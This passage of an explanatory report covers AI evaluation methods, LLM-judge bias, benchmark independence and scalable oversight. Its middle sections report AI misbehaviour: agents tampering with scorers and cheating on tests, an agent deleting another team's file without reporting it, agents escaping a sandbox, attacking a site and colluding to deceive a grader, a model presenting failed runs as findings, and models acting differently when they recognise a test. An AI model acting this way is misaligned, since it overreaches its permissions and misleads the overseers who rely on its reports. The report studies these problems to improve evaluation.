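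All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without showing how real judges behave. Even in the simulation, 100 graded answers were too few to firmly establish self-preference. The framework measures only how graders differ from one another, so people still have to decide whether to treat the human scores as the standard.

### Working with limits on the judge's error

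Sometimes a service can't estimate the error rates precisely but can be confident that the judge reaches a minimum standard. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, assume only that sensitivity is at least *a* and specificity at least *b*. The true accuracy then lies in this range, cut off at 0% and 100%:

(raw score + *b* − 1) ÷ *b* ≤ θ ≤ raw score ÷ *a*

If a judge accepts at least 90% of correct answers and rejects at least 70% of wrong ones, a model with a raw score of 70% has a true accuracy between 57% and 78%. A rival with a raw score of 74% has a true accuracy between 63% and 82%. The ranges overlap, so these assumptions don't establish which model is better. If the rival's wrong answers are hard to spot, and we can assume only that the judge rejects at least 55% of them, the rival's range widens to between 53% and 82%.

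Without any such minimum, the range is 0% to 100%, even if a large panel of judges is unanimous. Older methods could estimate accuracy from agreement between raters alone, but they usually assumed that raters made independent mistakes. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption because language models share so much training data. They also advise against reducing a panel's verdicts to a vote count, since two votes from reliable judges are better evidence than two from unreliable ones. When they graded text for toxicity with three models, using each model's own minimum roughly halved the width of the range.

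In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a range that is 75% likely given the human labels. This stops a few unusual labels from pulling the estimate far off. It also makes the estimate slightly biased, so an unrestricted method does better once there are enough labels.

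In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods, including PPI++. When the method estimated separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident, the error was as much as 30% lower. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

Agents add another difficulty, because a judge that is accurate on short runs may be less accurate on long ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a numerical example in which an agent's true success rate is 52.5%, but a correction based on short runs puts it at 43.1%. A more cautious approach is to correct only the runs for which there are suitable human labels. In the example, 20% of the runs lack such labels, and the other 80% contribute 44.5 percentage points to the overall success rate. The true rate must then be between 44.5%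 and 64.5%, depending on how many of the runs without suitable labels succeeded.

### Whether platforms publish corrected scores

Fiedler says it is common to report a judge's raw outputs without correction or confidence intervals. The scoring formulas described earlier for HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf and both services' versions of Harvey's legal test also count the judges' verdicts without correction. GDPval-AA is a partial exception because its ratings allow for judges' mistakes, though not for preferences that all the judges share.

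Correcting for judge error makes little difference on some tests. If a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, a model with a true accuracy of 70% has an expected raw score of 69.6%. The case for correction is stronger for rubrics and pairwise comparisons, where judges make more mistakes and human labels cost more.

Fiedler's checklist for reporting such results includes the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, the size of the calibration set, and whether the models shared that set. If a service published these figures for each model, readers could correct the scores themselves or see that two models are too close to rank.

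## Does a high automated score mean good work?

A score can mislead because the grader applied the test badly or because the test leaves out something the user needs. In the contract task, an agent that enters 1 November in the shared calendar passes the check. But that day is a Sunday, so the office manager may not see the entry until Monday, when it is too late to give notice. A more accurate grader wouldn't reveal this problem, so someone has to compare the work that passed with what users wanted.

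### Real work at Epoch AI

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. In that round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. Epoch AI then graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff.

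A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. A model that scores 65% can save less than 65% of the effort, because the criteria it met may have been the easy ones and a person still has to find and fix the mistakes.

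In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This work would have passed a rubric that required only that the experiment run and the report state a finding.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports the November round, which included newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

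This may be partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. In both rounds, models had the most trouble with judgment. On the research tasks in November, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the test is small. With 11 equally weighted tasks, scoring 85% instead of 30% on one task would raise a model's average by 5 points. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, and another employer might care less about flaws such as a cluttered chart.

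Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The scores therefore describe work that models can't yet do well enough and don't measure the share of Epoch AI's work that models can do. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay at 65% while models take over more of its work.

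### Code that passes its tests

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses problems that developers have already fixed in open-source projects. OpenAI explains that each problem comes with unit tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The grader runs these tests on the model's fix. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, also consider whether the code is easy to maintain and whether it could cause trouble elsewhere.

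METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested how often maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes automated tests (METR, 2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. According to LeadDev, they would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the changes that had passed the tests, depending on the model.

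LeadDev reports that maintainers approved only 68% of the known-good human changes that METR had mixed in, so METR compares agents with this figure instead of with 100%. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's passing changes, for example, the agent would do half as well as the human developers. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing changes.

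Reasons for rejecting the changes included poor code quality and damage to unrelated code. But The Decoder notes that many of the rejected changes failed to fix the underlying problem. In these cases the tests were too narrow even to check whether the code worked.

METR sent maintainers only the changes that passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected. This would understate the agents' performance if the tests often failed good code, but METR checked 27 issues and found that the tests had failed valid changes for only one of them.

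The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so today's models may do better. The agents also had no chance to revise their work, whereas a human developer can usually respond to a maintainer's comments, and some of the rejected changes may have needed only a small correction. According to daily.dev's summary, METR found weaker evidence that quality, as maintainers judge it, is improving more slowly than benchmark scores, which would mean the gap has been growing.

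FrontierCode is meant to close this gap by scoring code on the problems maintainers object to. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the first version in June 2026. AI Beat (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours building tasks for it and wrote a rubric for each task. The rubrics cover six aspects of a change, including whether it behaves correctly and whether it breaks something that used to work. A fix that passes its tests can still lose points if it is brittle or changes files it shouldn't.

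Maintainers have to do this work only once per task, and then fixed code and a model judge can grade any number of models. But the maintainers have to predict what they would object to, and new models may make mistakes nobody predicted. A service could estimate how many objections the rubrics miss by asking maintainers to review a sample of high-scoring changes, as METR did.

### Passing without doing the task

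An agent can also pass a test without doing what the task was meant to require. Researchers call this reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. If an agent can honestly do a share *h* of the tasks and gets away with cheating on a share *c* of the rest, its score is:

score = *h* + (1 − *h*)*c*

An agent that can do 50% of the tasks and cheats successfully on a fifth of the others scores 60%. It would rank above an agent that can do 55% and doesn't cheat.

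Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. In early December 2026, the results for 20 models included these:

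| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably separate it from the models ranked next to it. The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. But the rates depend on the scenarios, because an agent can cheat only where a shortcut exists. So the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't mean that 62.8% of its passes on other benchmarks are false.

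Cheating also depends on what agents are told about the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A service that tests teams of agents therefore can't stop cheating just by failing the submissions it catches.

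Agents have also cheated together outside such experiments. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

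Some services scan the records of agents' runs for signs that an agent looked up a published solution. Such a scan can find a search in the record, but it can't identify a solution the model reproduces from its training data. Efroni warns that both people and model judges can be unreliable at spotting subtler cheating. Efroni's version of Terminal-Bench therefore contains planted shortcuts, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This method reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but can miss shortcuts the designers didn't know about.

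Faked work may also be detectable only with the right tools. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a 3D image by GPT-5.5. To discover that it was fake, a grader had to open the project file and inspect the shapes. A judge that can't operate the software couldn't do this.

An agent can follow all the rules and still produce work for the grader instead of the user. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and Gray Swan found less cheating in GPT-6.2 Astra than in any other model. The two observations are compatible, and the model's 65% in Epoch AI's hand-graded study fits Mowshowitz's description. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,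 acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

### Leaked questions and private tests

If a model's training data included a test's questions and answers, the model may be able to answer from memory. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions leaked, and a model gets all of these right along with 60% of the others. It scores 64% and beats a rival that had seen none of the questions and scored 62%. This can happen without cheating, because people copy public questions onto websites that later become training data.

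One way to check for contamination is to give models a newer test of the same skill. Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy game that models know a lot about. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel. The model therefore won about a fifth as often as they did in the original and over a third as often in the sequel. If its skill had come mainly from memorised facts about the original, it should have done worse in the sequel.

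Many test makers prevent leaks by keeping their questions private, as Gray Swan does for its benchmarks and Harvey does for its legal tasks. Secrecy makes a score harder to inflate but also harder to check. For example, readers of the legal leaderboards couldn't discover the criteria that were impossible to meet, which Harvey removed. A company also can't tell whether private tasks resemble its own work unless the test makers publish some examples.

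Public tests have plenty of faults too. Epoch AI reviews benchmarks made by others, and Mantell and Stewart report that in October it verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge another four. A reviewer who can't see the questions is more likely to lack the information needed to judge a benchmark.

Keeping questions private also doesn't stop developers from training a model on similar ones. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a student for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The student may learn something useful, but the exam score rises faster than general ability. A legal model that had practised on thousands of rubrics like Harvey's could do well on the private tasks without having seen them, but do less well with a client whose request looks different.

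### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. An invented company, unusually tidy files or an obvious opportunity to cheat may reveal the test. This probably makes little difference on a maths question, as long as the model performs as well as it can either way. It matters much more when the test measures how a model tends to behave.

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of the test scenarios and never cheats in those, but cheats in 10% of the runs it believes are real work. Its cheating rate would be 2% in the test but 10% in customers' use. A service can reduce the problem by building scenarios from records of real work, or by checking whether agents behave the same way in live use.

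### What benchmarks can still predict

Benchmarks reflect large differences between models. In Epoch AI's October study, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even on clearly defined tasks that the leading closed models did fairly well. Benchmarks also rank the closed models higher. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, for example, the best open-weight model scored 160 and the two leading closed models both scored 171.

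The statistical method behind Epoch AI's index estimates each model's general capability from its results on many benchmarks. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* notes that these estimates correlate with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model is likely to fail it. Different tests therefore seem to measure some of the same ability. But time horizons also come from set tasks, so the correlation doesn't show how well either measure predicts a model's value to an employer. The paper adds that a model at expert level on the index has reached that level only on closed-ended benchmark tasks, which the human experts did in limited time.

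An index can correlate strongly with real work across many models and be little help in choosing between the best two. Suppose models' index scores range from 120 to 174, and their scores on real work rise steadily with the index, give or take 10 points. The correlation would be high, and the index would easily separate a model at 130 from one at 170. But two models that both score 174 on the index could be 17 points apart on real work.

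Scores for particular skills can help when models' overall scores are close. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's index when it came out. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so a company choosing a coding agent by the overall score would have picked the model with the weaker coding results. Similarly, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but calls it bad at software engineering.

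Epoch AI argued earlier in 2026 that GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, doesn't fully reflect real work, because models had matched experts on it but their economic impact remained limited. This is weak evidence against the test, since companies take time to change how they work even when a tool is good enough. Hong and colleagues give a more direct explanation, that work meeting most of the criteria still needs a person to check and repair it.

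Benchmarks barely cover many jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches the tasks in 29 benchmarks to those of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations have at least one task with five or more benchmark questions. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. True coverage is probably higher, since Mercor sells benchmarks and counts only some of the existing ones. An employer considering a model for one of the other jobs would still have to guess from its scores on different work or run their own test.

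## How independent are the platforms?

An outside organisation can run a platform and still depend on the developers it ranks. Those developers may pay for its services, give it early access to new models or make the model that does the grading.

### Who pays

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. That September it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which analyses models for developers and other businesses using votes from Arena's visitors. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), annualised revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so Arena cannot count on revenue continuing at the June rate.

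Some of these customers are the laboratories that Arena ranks. When the company, then called LMArena, launched the service with the post *New Product*, it promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". The Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) covers the October funding round that valued Arena at $3.1 billion. In its funding announcement, Arena wrote that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in actual use, and that it is taking on this role.

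A developer can't buy votes, because visitors vote before they learn the models' names. But Arena decides which models appear, how often, and what data their developers receive. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says it competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Surge AI and Mercor, which help developers improve their models. A developer could therefore pay Arena for feedback that helps its models rise in Arena's own rankings.

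Other platforms have smaller or less direct ties. Artificial Analysis offers data access, custom benchmarking and advisory services. Epoch AI relies mainly on philanthropy, but OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI told only the contributors who asked about the funding, which it has admitted was a mistake. It now plans to tell all contributors and to name the funders whenever it releases a benchmark.

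### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Arena of giving a few large developers an unfair advantage. They examined about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. Their main charge was that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

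Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model, and each copy's rating has a 95% margin of ±20 points. The highest of the ten ratings will, by chance, be about 16 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

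LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise. That is right, but a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from the noise. LMArena also argued that the advantage fades as people vote on the released model. If the luckiest of the ten copies doubles its vote count after release, and its rating combines the old and new votes, the excess falls from 16 points to 8.

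Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger figures, but their paper is inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Nobody outside the companies could see the scores of Meta's private versions, so the size of Meta's actual gain is unknown.

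New votes don't remove the advantage of picking the version that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will fit their models to Arena's voters without making them better at other work. Something similar happened with Llama 4. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered a version customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

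The researchers also objected that large developers received far more of Arena's data, with Google and OpenAI each getting about a fifth by their estimate. Adding Arena data to a small model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a model, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the trained model. ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's, but training on Arena data might still raise a model's scores from the judge more than its ratings from people.

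Part of the disagreement was over definitions. Arena complained that the researchers had put open models' share at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. The lower figure covered only fully open-source models. In the current version of the paper, fully open-source models have 8.9% of the data and other open-weight models have 29.7%. Together that is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena also denied favouring anyone, arguing that its policy had been public since March 2024 and let any developer test as many versions as capacity allowed. Equal rules can still favour companies with many versions to test. In their three months of monitoring, Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories.

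#### What changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. This is how they compare with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers get the results privately and can withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
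| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models mainly where more votes would make ratings more certain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
| List all the models removed | A public list of retired models |

Arena has therefore fully adopted only the last recommendation, but it has made other changes. It now marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy* applied a similar label only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel. A developer that releases a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

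Readers can now see that a score is preliminary, but not how many versions the developer tried first. The best score from 30 versions is likely to be more inflated than the best score from two.

### New owners

Several companies that sell tools for grading applications have also been acquired. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which makes open-source software for testing AI applications and finding their security weaknesses. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that work in businesses. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised the software would remain open source and continue to support models from many developers.

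OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo would create the clearest conflict of interest among these deals, because a company might use Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival's. Under the definition used here, Promptfoo would no longer be a third-party platform when it tests OpenAI's models. Its results could still be right, and customers can inspect the open-source code and run their own tests, but the parts that OpenAI builds into Frontier may be harder to check.

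Cisco has bought Galileo, which makes the small Luna-2 judges. According to Splunk, the product is now called Splunk Agent Observability. Cisco is best known for networking equipment and isn't one of the laboratories at the top of the leaderboards, so it has less reason than OpenAI to favour a particular model. It does benefit when customers find their agents reliable enough to keep using, but so did Galileo before the sale.

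In January 2026, the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse. Deichmann, Klingen and Rawert (2026), in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*, said that they planned no changes to Langfuse's licensing and that customers could still run it on their own computers. ClickHouse (2026) added that the core features would keep their MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code. Langfuse already stored its data in ClickHouse's database, so the sale deepens its dependence on that supplier but gives it no obvious reason to favour one language model over another.

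Patronus AI retired its evaluation platform, though it wasn't sold, and now makes training data and simulated environments in which models can practise tasks. Its work is for "frontier AI", so its natural customers are the developers whose models it used to help others test. It still publishes benchmarks, including one in October 2026. When a company sells training environments and also publishes benchmarks, readers need to know whether any of the tested models were trained in those environments. The change of business doesn't show that Patronus AI's earlier tests were biased.

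### Dependence without payment

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that independent evaluators must be free from the developer's influence and also able to run their tests, repeat them and keep doing so over time. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, for example, Kenya's AI safety institute built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running any models. Its staff co-authored the report, but this doesn't show that they could have repeated the test on their own.

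The researchers also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Groups that designed a test but did not control its computing power, funding or access to models had at most partial independence. This follows partly from the definition of independence, which includes the ability to continue testing. The distinction is still useful because a developer can withdraw free credits for its model at any time, while a grant usually lasts for the agreed period.

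Early access creates a similar dependence. Developers decide who can test a model before release, and a platform that publishes first attracts more readers. A platform might therefore soften an unfavourable finding to protect its access, even if nobody asks it to. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened, because they don't see what the platform left out.

Testing can also reveal the questions to developers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who connect their own servers to Arena can collect every prompt their models receive. A developer could do the same with a private benchmark unless it has agreed not to keep the prompts.

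Platforms also depend on companies for their tests. GDPval-AA uses OpenAI's tasks. In the Intelligence Index, GDP.pdf comes from Surge AI, AutomationBench from the workflow company Zapier, and FrontierCode from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. These three tests make up 25% of the index. Such companies know what the work involves, but they may choose tasks that suit the products they sell. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, which protects against misreported results but not against a slanted choice of tasks.

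The judges also often come from companies whose models are being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is the only judge in three tests that account for 30% of the index. In HealthBench, OpenAI supplied both the test and the judge, GPT-4.1. Judges can favour answers from their own model family, even if the developer doesn't interfere. The risk is smaller in tests with a reference answer, which make up 25 of those 30 percentage points. If a developer withdraws a judge, nobody can repeat the grading exactly. A service can avoid this by using an open-weight judge and keeping a copy.

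### What independent tests have found

The most direct evidence on whether developers inflate their scores comes from Epoch AI, which compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own reruns. It chose the best model it had tested from each of eight developers:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
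| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch AI compared eight of its own scores with the scores developers had published. Mistral hadn't published one, so Epoch AI used a score from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Six of the seven developer-published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average gap for the seven was only 1.1 points, which could also be chance.

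The comparison would probably have exposed a large exaggeration but not a small one. Because Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high to stand out. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer, so it omits the 10-point gap that Epoch AI found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Reruns of agent tests can differ more. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron reran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the test by adjusting it in o1's favour, but concedes that the changes could perhaps be justified. Either way, a buyer couldn't fairly compare OpenAI's figure with scores other models got under different conditions.

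Outsiders can also find problems with the platforms. Singh and colleagues were not neutral, since Cohere had its own models on the leaderboard, which they disclosed. But they relied heavily on data Arena had published, so others could check their claims, and Arena changed some of its rules.

### What to look for

Readers should first find out who paid for a test and what else the platform sells. AEF-1, a standard for third-party AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further. It recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit, and that the field move towards forms of payment that don't make auditors financially dependent on those companies. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that an organisation shouldn't provide services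 to a developer and later audit it. Arena sells evaluations to laboratories, so under that rule it couldn't later audit those customers.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The requirement applies to the developers, not to the platforms that rank them, and doesn't in itself set a standard for automated graders.

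Published grading prompts let readers check what the judge had to decide and what information it received. Publishing the models' outputs and the verdicts is even more useful, because other people can then regrade the same work. After the Llama 4 dispute, for example, Arena released more than 2,000 comparisons so that the public could read the answers that had won votes. Platforms that keep their tests private can at least let an outside reviewer see them.

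A method is repeatable if another group could run the same test and expect a similar score. To make this possible, the platform has to name the exact versions of the model and judge, describe the harness and settings, and give the number of attempts. For models tested before release, it should also say how many versions the developer tried.

Sometimes a platform can't get the access or information it needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that evaluators be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. A leaderboard could do the same by listing the model without a score and explaining why.

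## What is scalable oversight?

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that nobody can judge reliably, or that is too expensive to judge often. This matters for third-party evaluation because an outside reviewer can regrade a platform's published outputs only if the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Researchers use the term for two problems.

### Cost and knowledge

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the problem of training a system when thorough evaluation takes too long to do often. In its example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot want a result that would please a user who spent hours inspecting it. No user will do that after every training run, so the designers reward the robot for something quicker to check, such as having no visible dirt. The robot can then earn its reward by hiding the mess under a rug. A user who lifted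 the rug would see the mess, but nobody has time to lift it often enough. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few thorough inspections with many quick checks, and letting the robot request an inspection when it would learn most from one.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), wanted supervision that stays reliable "past the point that models start to achieve broadly human-level performance". At that point a supervisor may not know enough to judge the work, even with unlimited time, and the model may be trying to mislead the supervisor. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both problems in its definition of scalable oversight.

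Companies that sell evaluation tools mostly work on making evaluation cheaper. Small judge models such as Galileo's are useful when a person could grade any single answer from an application but could not grade all of them.

A model judge makes it affordable to grade a million easy answers, but it may not help with answers that nobody knows how to check. Statistical corrections don't help with those answers, because they rely on people grading a sample correctly. If people can only guess, a judge that agrees with them may just be repeating their guesses, and a more accurate judge will look inaccurate.

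*Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes how Anthropic used AI feedback to make a model less harmful, sets two conditions for using AI to supervise more powerful AI. The supervisor's abilities have to keep pace with those of the system it supervises, and the supervisor has to stay aligned with people's goals. Adding more judges of the same kind does not meet either condition.

### The main methods

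Suppose a model writes a 2,000-line program that calculates staff pensions, and the manager who ordered it can't read code. The four main methods of scalable oversight would help her check the program in different ways.

#### Critiques

1. A model writes the program.
2. A second model, or another copy of the first, looks for flaws and describes them.
3. The manager checks the flaws it describes and decides whether to accept the program.

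The critic might report that the program ignores part-years, so someone who worked 9 years and 11 months gets a pension for 9 years. The manager could not have found this in the code, but she can confirm it by entering one employee's dates.

The method works if the critic finds flaws that the supervisor would miss, the supervisor can confirm them, and the critic doesn't invent too many others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. One of these studies, from 2022, found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to critique, so using more capable models doesn't automatically make the method more reliable.

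#### Debate

A critic that is wrong may still convince the manager. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, another model gets to reply:

1. Two models take opposing positions, such as "the program is correct" and "the program is wrong".
2. They argue in turns or at the same time, and each can point out errors in the other's argument.
3. A person or a weaker model reads the arguments and chooses a winner.
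4. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives a reward.

In the example, the first model might reply that the pension rules require the program to ignore part-years. The critic could then quote the rule, and the manager would only have to read one sentence. A debate is meant to narrow a large question to a small one that the judge can answer.

Debate works only if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds that models' ability to refute arguments has to grow along with their general ability to argue. Otherwise, a dishonest model could win with an argument so complicated that its opponent can't show the judge where it fails.

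Researchers have proved mathematically that some forms of debate can catch a dishonest model. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), these proofs assume that an efficient algorithm checks the debate and needs only a few human judgments. When a person does all the checking, any guarantee also depends on how often they make mistakes.

#### Breaking a task into checkable parts

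1. A person or model divides the task into smaller tasks.
2. Models do the small tasks, dividing them again if they are still too hard to check.
3. The supervisor checks the small results and how they fit together.

The manager could ask for a separate calculation for each pension rule and check each against an example worked out by hand. Amodei and colleagues described a similar arrangement in which a top-level agent delegates work to sub-agents and rewards them for completing it. Recursive reward modelling is a related method in which people use a model to help them supervise a second model, and use another model to help them supervise the helper.

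For this to work, the parts have to be easy enough to check, and correct parts have to add up to a correct whole. A program could apply every pension rule correctly but in the wrong order. Small mistakes also accumulate. If each of 200 parts has a 0.5% chance of containing an error that the supervisor misses, the whole has a 37% chance of being free of such errors.

Dividing an answer into steps can also make the work worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, told a model to write its maths solutions in short numbered steps so that a weaker judge could follow them. During training, the model's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than it did without this format. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the maths. The experiment tested layout more than true decomposition, because the judge still had to grade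 the whole solution at once.

#### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

1. A weak supervisor labels examples, making some mistakes. In the pension example, a small model might label programs as correct or incorrect.
2. Developers train a more capable model on these labels.
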